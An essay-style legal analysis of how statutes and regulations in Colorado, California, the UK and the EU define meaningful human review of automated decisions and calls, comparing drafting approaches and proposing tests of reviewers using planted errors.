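A company must give notice that it uses covered software, but a prominent public notice is enough. If a decision goes against someone, the company has thirty days to send her a plain description of the decision and the software's role in it. She can then ask for the sources of the data, correct mistakes in the data, and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

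The act defines that review in some detail. The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision and must:

1. consider the primary evidence that is relevant and available;
2. have training in conducting such reviews;
3. not "default to the system output"; and
4. have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

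The first condition is the easiest to check, because an investigator can see whether the reviewer opened the applicant's payslips or only the software's summary. The third addresses automation bias directly but is hard to prove in any single case, because a reviewer who agrees with the software after an hour's work has not defaulted to it. An investigator would have to look at how the reviewer handled many cases and how long each took.

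In Amsterdam, Uber cited its human reviewers as a reason Article 22 did not apply. In Colorado, a company owes the notice and the later review if the software materially influenced the result, even if a person took part from the start. Good human review at the first stage can help a company avoid the act only if it makes the software's influence negligible.

However, the right is heavily qualified, because the company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender that refuses 10,000 people a month might say it can't afford to reconsider them all. The Austrian data protection authority accepted a rather similar argument when it let an energy supplier automate its credit checks. But only people who ask get a review, and they would usually be a small share of those refused. The attorney general must adopt rules on the review by 1 January 2027, the day the act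 starts to apply.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030 he must usually first give a company sixty days to correct a violation, unless it can't be corrected or the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time. New York City's experience suggests that this arrangement won't find many companies that fail to make the required disclosures.

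People can still sue under Colorado's discrimination laws, and under the act, using ADMT is no defence. If a court finds discrimination in a decision influenced by software the act covers, it must divide the fault between the software's developer and the company that used it. So a developer like Workday could not avoid all liability just because a recruiter made the final decision.

### California's privacy agency changes its mind

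California's privacy rules started with broader wording than Colorado's but ended close to "solely". A 2023 draft, which Inside Privacy quotes, covered any system that used computation "as whole or part of a system" to make a decision or "facilitate human decisionmaking". The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (November 2024) covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision, meaning that a person used its output as "a key factor".

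The agency gave the example of a score that a reviewer uses as "a primary factor". SHRM, an association of human resources managers, noticed the word "a". A decision can have several primary factors, so the draft could cover a score that didn't outweigh every other factor. New York City's rules would usually leave out such a score.

The 2024 draft also contained two examples about spreadsheets. In the first, a company analyses data on its best managers to find their common traits, looks for those traits among junior staff, and promotes the people who have them. In the second, a manager enters the ratings that colleagues gave each junior employee and uses the spreadsheet to calculate a final score. The draft covered only the first use, because the spreadsheet in the second just organised judgments that people had made. These examples come closer than anything else in the texts to describing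 the difference between using software to calculate and using it to judge. The agency later deleted them as unnecessary.

Businesses objected that the California Privacy Protection Agency had no power to regulate so much. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the draft turned a privacy law into general regulation of AI. It wanted the right to opt out to cover only significant decisions that software made without human involvement. Another commenter, in a collection the agency published, argued that by covering technology that facilitates "human decisionmaking", the agency had admitted that it was regulating decisions that were not automated.

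This argument was stronger in California than it would have been in Colorado. Colorado's legislature could choose any definition, but California's agency had to write its rules within a statute that mentions "automated decisionmaking technology". But a technology can automate most of a decision and leave a small part to a person, so the statute's wording doesn't clearly rule out the broader draft.

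The California Privacy Protection Agency's board adopted the final rules in July 2025. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency narrowed the definition to focus on a higher-risk use, "a use without any human involvement", to simplify compliance, and to align the rules more closely with those of other jurisdictions. It also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the definition of significant decisions, and said it might revisit both definitions.

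### What a Californian reviewer must do

In the final text, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), technology "substantially" replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement". The word "substantially" therefore adds much less than it appears to. What matters is the definition of human involvement, which requires the reviewer to:

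1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
3. have authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The resulting definition covers less than the drafts did but more than a literal reading of "solely" would. If anything besides the score is relevant, a reviewer who sees only the score fails the second test, and the decision counts as made by the software alone. The agency's description is a little misleading, since its rules also cover some decisions where a person was involved but did too little.

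The test also sets no minimum review time and doesn't require the business to record what the reviewer looked at. Nor does it protect a reviewer whose manager scolds her for overruling the software, whereas the EU's Platform Work Directive gives that protection to people who oversee platforms' systems. It is unclear whether "any other information" includes facts that the business doesn't have but could get with a phone call. Few reviewers would pass if it does, but excluding those facts could let a business pass more easily by collecting less.

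A business that uses covered technology for a significant decision must give notice beforehand. It must also let people opt out, with some exceptions, such as when it offers an appeal to a human reviewer, and explain the technology's logic and the outcome to anyone who asks. A business whose reviewers pass the test has none of these duties, so someone turned down by a conscientious reviewer has no right under these rules to learn about a score that the reviewer found decisive, though she would have that right in Colorado.

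One argument for California's approach is that it rewards a company whose reviewers really examine files, whereas a Colorado company that improves its first review may still have to give all the same notices. Some of the weaker reviewers in the studies would fail California's test, which would give their employers a reason to provide them with more time and information. But the incentive works only if somebody checks what reviewers do, and the business itself is the first to judge whether they pass.

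The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted the term "artificial intelligence" from its rules. One commenter objected, fearing that companies would call their algorithms AI and claim to be exempt. The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that meets the definition, whatever its name, which seems right.

### "Meaningful" in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the word "solely" and defined it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human ..." in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. A minister can make regulations on whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

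Under the statutory definition, a token reviewer doesn't count as meaningful human involvement, a point European regulators could make only in guidelines. But the definition doesn't specify what makes involvement meaningful, and profiling is the only consideration it lists. A company whose reviewer follows a profile closely will find it harder to argue that her involvement is meaningful, though the act doesn't treat that reliance as conclusive.

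Under the ICO's guidance on AI, which was written for the earlier wording, reviewers should weigh up and interpret the software's recommendation and consider all the available data and other factors. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. This resembles the Californian test, which companies must satisfy as written, but a British court may depart from the ICO's guidance.

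Parliament tightened the definition but relaxed the restrictions on decisions that meet it. A company may now make most solely automated decisions if it has an ordinary legal ground for using the data. The old strict limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In the other cases, people still get safeguards, including information about the decision, the right to contest it and the right to have a person intervene. A company therefore has less to gain than before from claiming that its reviewer plays a meaningful part in the decision.

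### The EU changes its credit law but not Article 22

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, avoids the argument over "solely" in consumer lending. If a lender's assessment of whether a consumer can repay "involves" automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention. That means she can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, give her own point of view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the loan decision.

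Nearly every lender uses some automated processing, so lenders gain little by arguing about who made the decision. A borrower no longer has to show that a bureau's score played a "determining role", as she does when she relies on the SCHUFA judgment. However, the directive doesn't cover mortgages or, generally, loans above €100,000. It also doesn't specify how carefully the lender must conduct the review, so the review could also be nominal.

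Article 22 still has its 2016 wording. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. The new version would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with rules on when such decisions are allowed. It would also have clarified that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

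That second change would have helped businesses in a common dispute, since a lender, for example, wouldn't have had to show that human checks were impractical. But the proposal kept the word "solely", so it wouldn't have addressed decisions that people and software share. In 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the rewrite of Article 22 from its compromise text. That removal isn't final, because the European Parliament must also agree to the law.

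### From California's SB 7 to SB 947

California's legislature has tried another trigger for employers, one that requires human review instead of treating it as an exemption. Its first attempt, SB 7, would have stopped businesses from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. It would also have banned uses such as inferring a worker's religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The bill also covered hiring and promotion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025.

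In his veto message, quoted by HR Dive, Newsom said he shared the concern but that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought its restrictions were too broad. The objection to notices has some merit, since a worker who gets one for every scheduling program will soon stop reading them.

State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, followed it in 2026 with SB 947, which focuses on firing and discipline. Newsom signed it on 30 September as part of a package of AI laws that also requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff (*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026)). Unions had campaigned for these laws. New California statutes ordinarily take effect on 1 January of the following year.

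SB 947 bars an employer from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision using other information, such as managers' evaluations, colleagues' reviews or the personnel file. According to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), the employer must also tell the worker in writing that it primarily used AI, describe the data about her that the system used, and name a person who can explain the decision.

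"Corroborate" is a stricter requirement than "review". A reviewer who rereads the software's report and agrees with it has reviewed the decision without corroborating it. He needs evidence from another source, and if he finds none, the employer presumably can't go ahead. An investigator could look for that evidence in the worker's file. The protection would be weaker if the manager's evaluation simply repeated the software's ratings, which could easily happen where the same program also measures performance.

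The word "primarily" raises the same problem as New York City's law, because the employer's duties depend on how much weight it gives the software. An employer could say that the software's report was one of several considerations and that none was primary, and so avoid having to corroborate the report or give notice. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* had described the bill more broadly, as requiring human verification when employers use these systems "to assist" in such decisions. If the law used "assist", an employer couldn't avoid the duty by giving the software less weight, but it might also have to give notice whenever a manager checked a time sheet.

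## Drafting alternatives tried on the same five arrangements

A legislature that wants to regulate automated calls or decisions has roughly six ways to define what it covers, and many laws combine two of them:

1. Absence of a person: the law applies to conduct that is "solely" automated or happens "without human intervention".
2. Influence: it applies if software contributed more than a stated amount to the result.
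3. Quality of review: it applies unless a person with enough information, time, competence and authority made the decision.
4. Output: it applies if someone hears or reads what a machine produced.
5. Presumption: if software took part, the law treats the conduct as automated until the company proves that a person was in charge.
6. No automation definition: the same duties apply however the company acts.

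The table applies a simple version of each drafting alternative to the five arrangements. It treats calls and decisions alike, which few real laws do. Most entries are predictions, because courts have ruled on only a few of these combinations.

| Definition | A: click-to-call | B: played recordings | C: monitored AI voice | D: person reading an AI script | E: person approving a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
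| Absence of a person | Disputed | Not covered | Disputed | Not covered | Disputed |
| Influence | Covered | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Quality of review | Covered | Not covered | Disputed | Disputed | Covered |
| Output | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Disputed | Not covered |
| Presumption | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| No automation definition | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

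### The clicker and the monitor

An absence test may exempt an arrangement in which the worker decides nothing and cover one in which the worker might do some good. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, explain this by distinguishing a gate from a switch. A person is a gate if the process produces nothing until she acts, and a switch if the process runs by itself but she can stop or change it. The roofing company's worker in arrangement A is a gate, because no call goes out until she clicks. The employee watching eight AI calls in arrangement C is only a switch, but she might notice the AI misleading a customer and interrupt.

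The bank employee in arrangement E is also a gate, because Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as one "however routine". They don't think this is enough to make him a good overseer, since he would also need information, ability and authority.

Whether someone is a gate also depends on the step. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route. A law that uses an absence test should therefore name the step the test applies to, such as choosing the number or dialling it.

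### Other unexpected results

An output test covers the alarm seller's calls in arrangement B because the customer hears recordings. An influence test might not cover them, because the software suggests nothing to the seller. A lawyer for the customer could answer that the buttons limit what the seller can say, and "constraining" is one of the kinds of influence in Colorado's new act. The two "not covered" entries for review and presumption assume that the seller handles one call at a time. Both would probably change if she had three calls open.

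In arrangement D, the result under a review test depends on whether the debt collector's employer lets him skip or change lines without penalty. If so, he has some claim to be in charge of the call. An output test that includes text leaves the same doubt about his script as the FCC's proposed definition did.

Software may well write the refusal letter in arrangement E. If so, an output test would apply to the letter, and the applicant would learn that a machine had written it, but she wants to know what decided her application.

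The presumption and the review test give different results only in arrangements C and D, where the company would have trouble proving what its employee contributed. A law without an automation definition covers everything, but it usually gives people no right to learn that software was involved.

### What each definition costs

Critics of an absence test usually object that people lose their rights when a company adds a nominal reviewer. *Humanwashing* (2026) adds that when a person's involvement puts a decision outside the GDPR's protection, the public may learn nothing about that decision. Adding the word "meaningful", as the UK did, means token reviewers don't count, but *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports criticism that the UK's version is ambiguous and still encourages token involvement. One advantage of an absence test is that it doesn't cover ordinary office software.

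An influence test has trouble leaving out minor uses of software. A letting agent who uses a spreadsheet to divide each applicant's income by the rent has let software influence her choice of tenant, but few people would want her to send out notices about it. Yet a law that exempted all spreadsheets would also exempt many credit scores, because a spreadsheet can easily hold a formula with twelve characteristics. The better exemptions depend on whether the software combines facts into a judgment about someone, though even dividing income by rent does this a little.

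Influence tests may also discourage real review, because a careful lender can owe the same notices as a careless one, as in Colorado. This objection is strongest where coverage brings expensive duties, such as letting applicants refuse the software. If the only duties are notice and reasons, a careful lender loses little by being covered.

A review test favors careful lenders, but a company might pass it by making review possible without ensuring that anyone does it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives an example from American medicine. Under a 2016 law, software that advises doctors can avoid approval as a medical device if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The law requires only that the designer intend to make such review possible, so the software's status stays the same even if a doctor follows every recommendation without checking.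 Developers at Duke University worked with regulators to ensure that Sepsis Watch, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, counted as support for doctors and not as a diagnostic device.

The EU's AI Act treats oversight mainly as a duty. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that people must be able to override a high-risk system, and that the organisation using it must assign competent, trained staff with enough authority. Assigning them does not release the organisation from the Act's other duties. How much a system influences decisions still helps determine whether it counts as high-risk, so its influence can still be disputed. The duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027.

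A presumption is simple for the applicant, but the company has to keep records of how its reviewers work, which is expensive. An honest small firm with no records would fare worse than a large one with good paperwork. An output test is easier to apply, since the customer can testify to what she heard, but it may miss arrangement D.

### A reviewer who changes 2 percent of results

A review test or a presumption is only as good as the evidence about the reviewer. Suppose a lender's reviewer handles 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each if he takes no breaks. He changes eight of them, so his override rate is 2 percent. That figure could describe either of these reviewers:

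| | Careful reviewer, good model | Inattentive reviewer, bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations among the 400 | 9 | 80 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 8 | 8 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors that get through | 1 | 72 |

The lender could tell the careful reviewer from the inattentive one by adding 20 cases it knows are wrong, without telling the reviewer which they are. Each reviewer now has 420 cases and about 69 seconds for each. The careful reviewer catches 18 of the 20, and the inattentive one catches 2.

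The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors the model made. If a reviewer catches 90 percent of the planted errors and corrects eight real ones, the model probably made about nine (8 ÷ 0.9). If he catches only 10 percent, it probably made about 80 (8 ÷ 0.1), leaving about 72 people with the wrong result.

The estimate assumes that the eight changes were right, which someone must check, and that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If a planted case lists a bus driver with an income of £3 million, even the inattentive reviewer will catch the error. The lender also has to count how many ordinary cases the reviewer changes, because someone who reversed every recommendation would catch all 20 planted errors.

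Twenty cases are enough to distinguish these two reviewers. A reviewer who catches half of such errors on average would catch 18 or more out of 20 only about once in 5,000 tries. But 20 cases are too few for a strict pass mark. If a law required catching 16, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors on average would fail more than a third of the time by chance.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend testing people who supervise AI agents with planted errors. They call missed errors "direct evidence of degraded judgement" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also suggest watching whether review time falls while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to look for the planted errors at the expense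 of real ones.

### What a statute would need

A legislature could let a company claim an exemption for human review only if its review process passes such a test. The statute would need at least these provisions:

- A definition of a wrong case. In lending, this could be a file for which the lender's own written policy gives a clear answer, such as one that counts a repaid debt as still owing. Hiring has fewer clear answers.
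- An independent tester who chooses the errors, varies their difficulty and hides them among ordinary files.
- Protection for applicants. The tester could use old files with the names changed, so that nobody loses a loan because of a planted mistake.
- A minimum number of cases, which the tester could collect over several months.
- A consequence for failure. The simplest would be to treat the company's decisions as automated until the process passes.
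- A ban on punishing individual reviewers for their scores, since the company sets their workload.

The test should be compulsory for any company that wants the exemption. If it were voluntary, a lender could choose not to test its reviewers, to avoid creating evidence against itself that it might have to disclose.

US railroad regulation offers a partial precedent. As Crootof and colleagues describe it, companies must record their assumptions about how well people will perform alongside automated train controls, so that someone can later compare those assumptions with experience. A similar rule could require lenders to record how many of the software's errors they expect their reviewers to catch. But railroads have a specialist regulator and accidents that everyone can see, while a wrongly refused loan leaves much less evidence.

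Other checks would take more of the reviewers' time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several known remedies for rubber-stamping, including having reviewers reach a judgment before they see the recommendation and give a written reason whether they agree or disagree. A reviewer with 72 seconds per file can hardly do either. Even if he judged only a tenth of the files from scratch, at ten minutes each, those 40 files would take 400 of his 480 minutes. The lender would need nearly twice as many reviewers or would have to send them fewer cases.

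### Proposals from scholars

Some scholars would start from what the person appears to do. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, sort systems by whether a human seems to be involved and whether one really is. The two can differ in either direction:

| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| A person seems involved | "Manifest humanity" | "Skeuomorphic humanity" |
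| No person seems involved | "Faux automation" | "Full automation" |

Skeuomorphic design keeps an old feature as decoration, such as the shutter sound on a phone camera. Their example of a decorative human is a clerk at a motor vehicle office who refuses an application over a technicality and has no power to make an exception. The bank employee in arrangement E may be in the same position, and so may the debt collector in D if he has to read every line.

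Arrangement C could be faux automation if the customer realises the voice is artificial but doesn't know an employee is reading the transcript. She might tell a machine things she wouldn't tell a stranger. Google's telephone assistant Duplex also mixed automation with human work. In 2019 Google said people had started about a quarter of Duplex's calls and stepped in on about 15 percent of those that began automatically.

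Brennan-Marquez and colleagues worry that people who misunderstand a system can't challenge it effectively, and that the public can't decide how much automation it wants. Their analysis supports a rule barring companies from presenting someone as the decision-maker if he can't change the result. It would handle arrangement D better than most definitions in the table, because nobody would have to measure how much the software contributed. But the rule would only make companies honest about the reviewer, so a bank could comply by adding a sentence to its refusal letter.

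Crootof and colleagues want legislators to state what role the person is meant to serve. They describe nine roles, including correcting errors, slowing a system down, protecting someone's job and taking the blame. Each role has different requirements. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who only explains a decision just needs to understand it.

This would have helped with telephone marketing. The EU's drafters valued human callers largely because paying them limited the number of calls. If that is the person's role, the law should require an employee to stay on each call. Crootof and colleagues suggest regulators could ask companies to describe the role themselves, scrutinize them less if they defend the description well, and presume bad faith if they refuse or give a false one.

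They mainly recommend regulating the whole system, including workload, training and screen design, instead of just adding a person. They admit that this may take "complex, detailed, even heavy-handed regulation" and may not always be worth the effort. Such regulation seems easier to justify for trains and nuclear reactors, their main examples along with medical devices, than for a company that sells loft insulation.

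Palmiotto would ask what the software's output does, such as sorting cases, raising suspicion about someone or serving as evidence, rather than whether a decision was automated. In one of her examples, a Canadian tribunal revoked the refugee status of two sisters from Somalia, relying mainly on a photo comparison by facial recognition software. A person made the decision, so Article 22 of the GDPR would not have applied to a similar case in Europe. But if the comparison counts as evidence, the sisters have a right to see and challenge it. The sisters challenged the decision, and a Canadian court found it unreasonable.

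The same idea would help the applicant in arrangement E, because the score is evidence against her whether or not the employee thought about it. But Palmiotto writes about public authorities, which already have to follow rules on evidence and fair hearings. A private bank generally doesn't, so a legislature would have to give its applicants those rights.

AI agents add a problem of scale because one task may involve hundreds of small actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a technical way to apply Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact cases. The agent would carry a credential linking it to a responsible official and have to stop and refer the final decision to a person. This should leave a good record of who approved what, but not of whether the official read what they approved. Baum and Laux suggest that setting limits on an agent before it starts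 may work better, since its speed can make live supervision ineffective.

Mitchell and colleagues think that supervising software all day erodes the attention and skill reviewers need to correct it. They recommend regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, and keeping reviewers separate from anyone who benefits when the software's work is approved. A statute could easily require that separation, for example by barring a lender from paying its reviewers by the number of cases they clear.

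*Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the people who work with an AI system to those outside that process. A company would then gain less by adding an employee to take the blame. The rule would help most when someone's loss is large enough to sue over, and a household's loss from an unwanted call usually isn't.

### Two sample clauses

The following clauses combine several of these definitions. They are illustrations, not language from any law or bill. The first concerns calls:

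> A business needs a person's prior consent for a marketing call if that person hears a recording or a software-generated voice at any point in the call. It also needs consent if software chooses or dials the number, unless the business proves that one employee handled only that call from the moment somebody answered.

This covers the clips in arrangement B and the AI voice in C, and a company couldn't avoid it by having a worker say hello first. In arrangement A, the roofing company needs consent if the worker who clicks passes the call to a colleague, as the clicker agents in Collins did, but not if she does the talking herself.

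The clause still fails in arrangement D. It doesn't cover the debt collector's call, which isn't marketing, and it wouldn't cover a sales agent who read an AI script in his own voice and stayed on one call at a time. It also covers too much. A live salesman would need consent to play a recording of the contract terms, or even to have a machine tell the customer "this call may be recorded". An exception for short recordings would solve this, but the legislature would have to decide how short. It's also unclear whether software that changes a worker's accent "generates" her voice under the clause, and the clause could require consent when a disabled salesman speaks through a device.

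The second clause concerns decisions:

> A business that uses a score, ranking or recommendation from software when deciding whether to give someone credit, work or housing must tell that person and give its reasons. The person may also have an employee reconsider the decision, unless the business proves that the employee who first made it examined the evidence, had authority to decide otherwise, and worked under a review process that passed an independent test with planted errors in the past year.

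In arrangement E, the bank has to disclose the software and give reasons even if its employee is excellent. The applicant can also demand reconsideration, because the bank can't show that the employee examined anything beyond the mark and the score. A bank with a careful, tested reviewer avoids the duty to reconsider, so it has some reason to pay for one.

A company could try to avoid this clause by having an AI agent summarise applications without scoring them, and Colorado's act may leave the same gap. The clause would also cover a shop owner who ranks three job applicants in a spreadsheet. She would have to tell them so, and because she could hardly pay for an independent test, she might have to reconsider a decision she had already made carefully.

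A good test result describes the process over a year, so it can't show whether the reviewer was exhausted when he reached a particular applicant's file. If the applicant gets reconsideration, the clause sets no standard for it, so a second employee could confirm the refusal as quickly as the first did.
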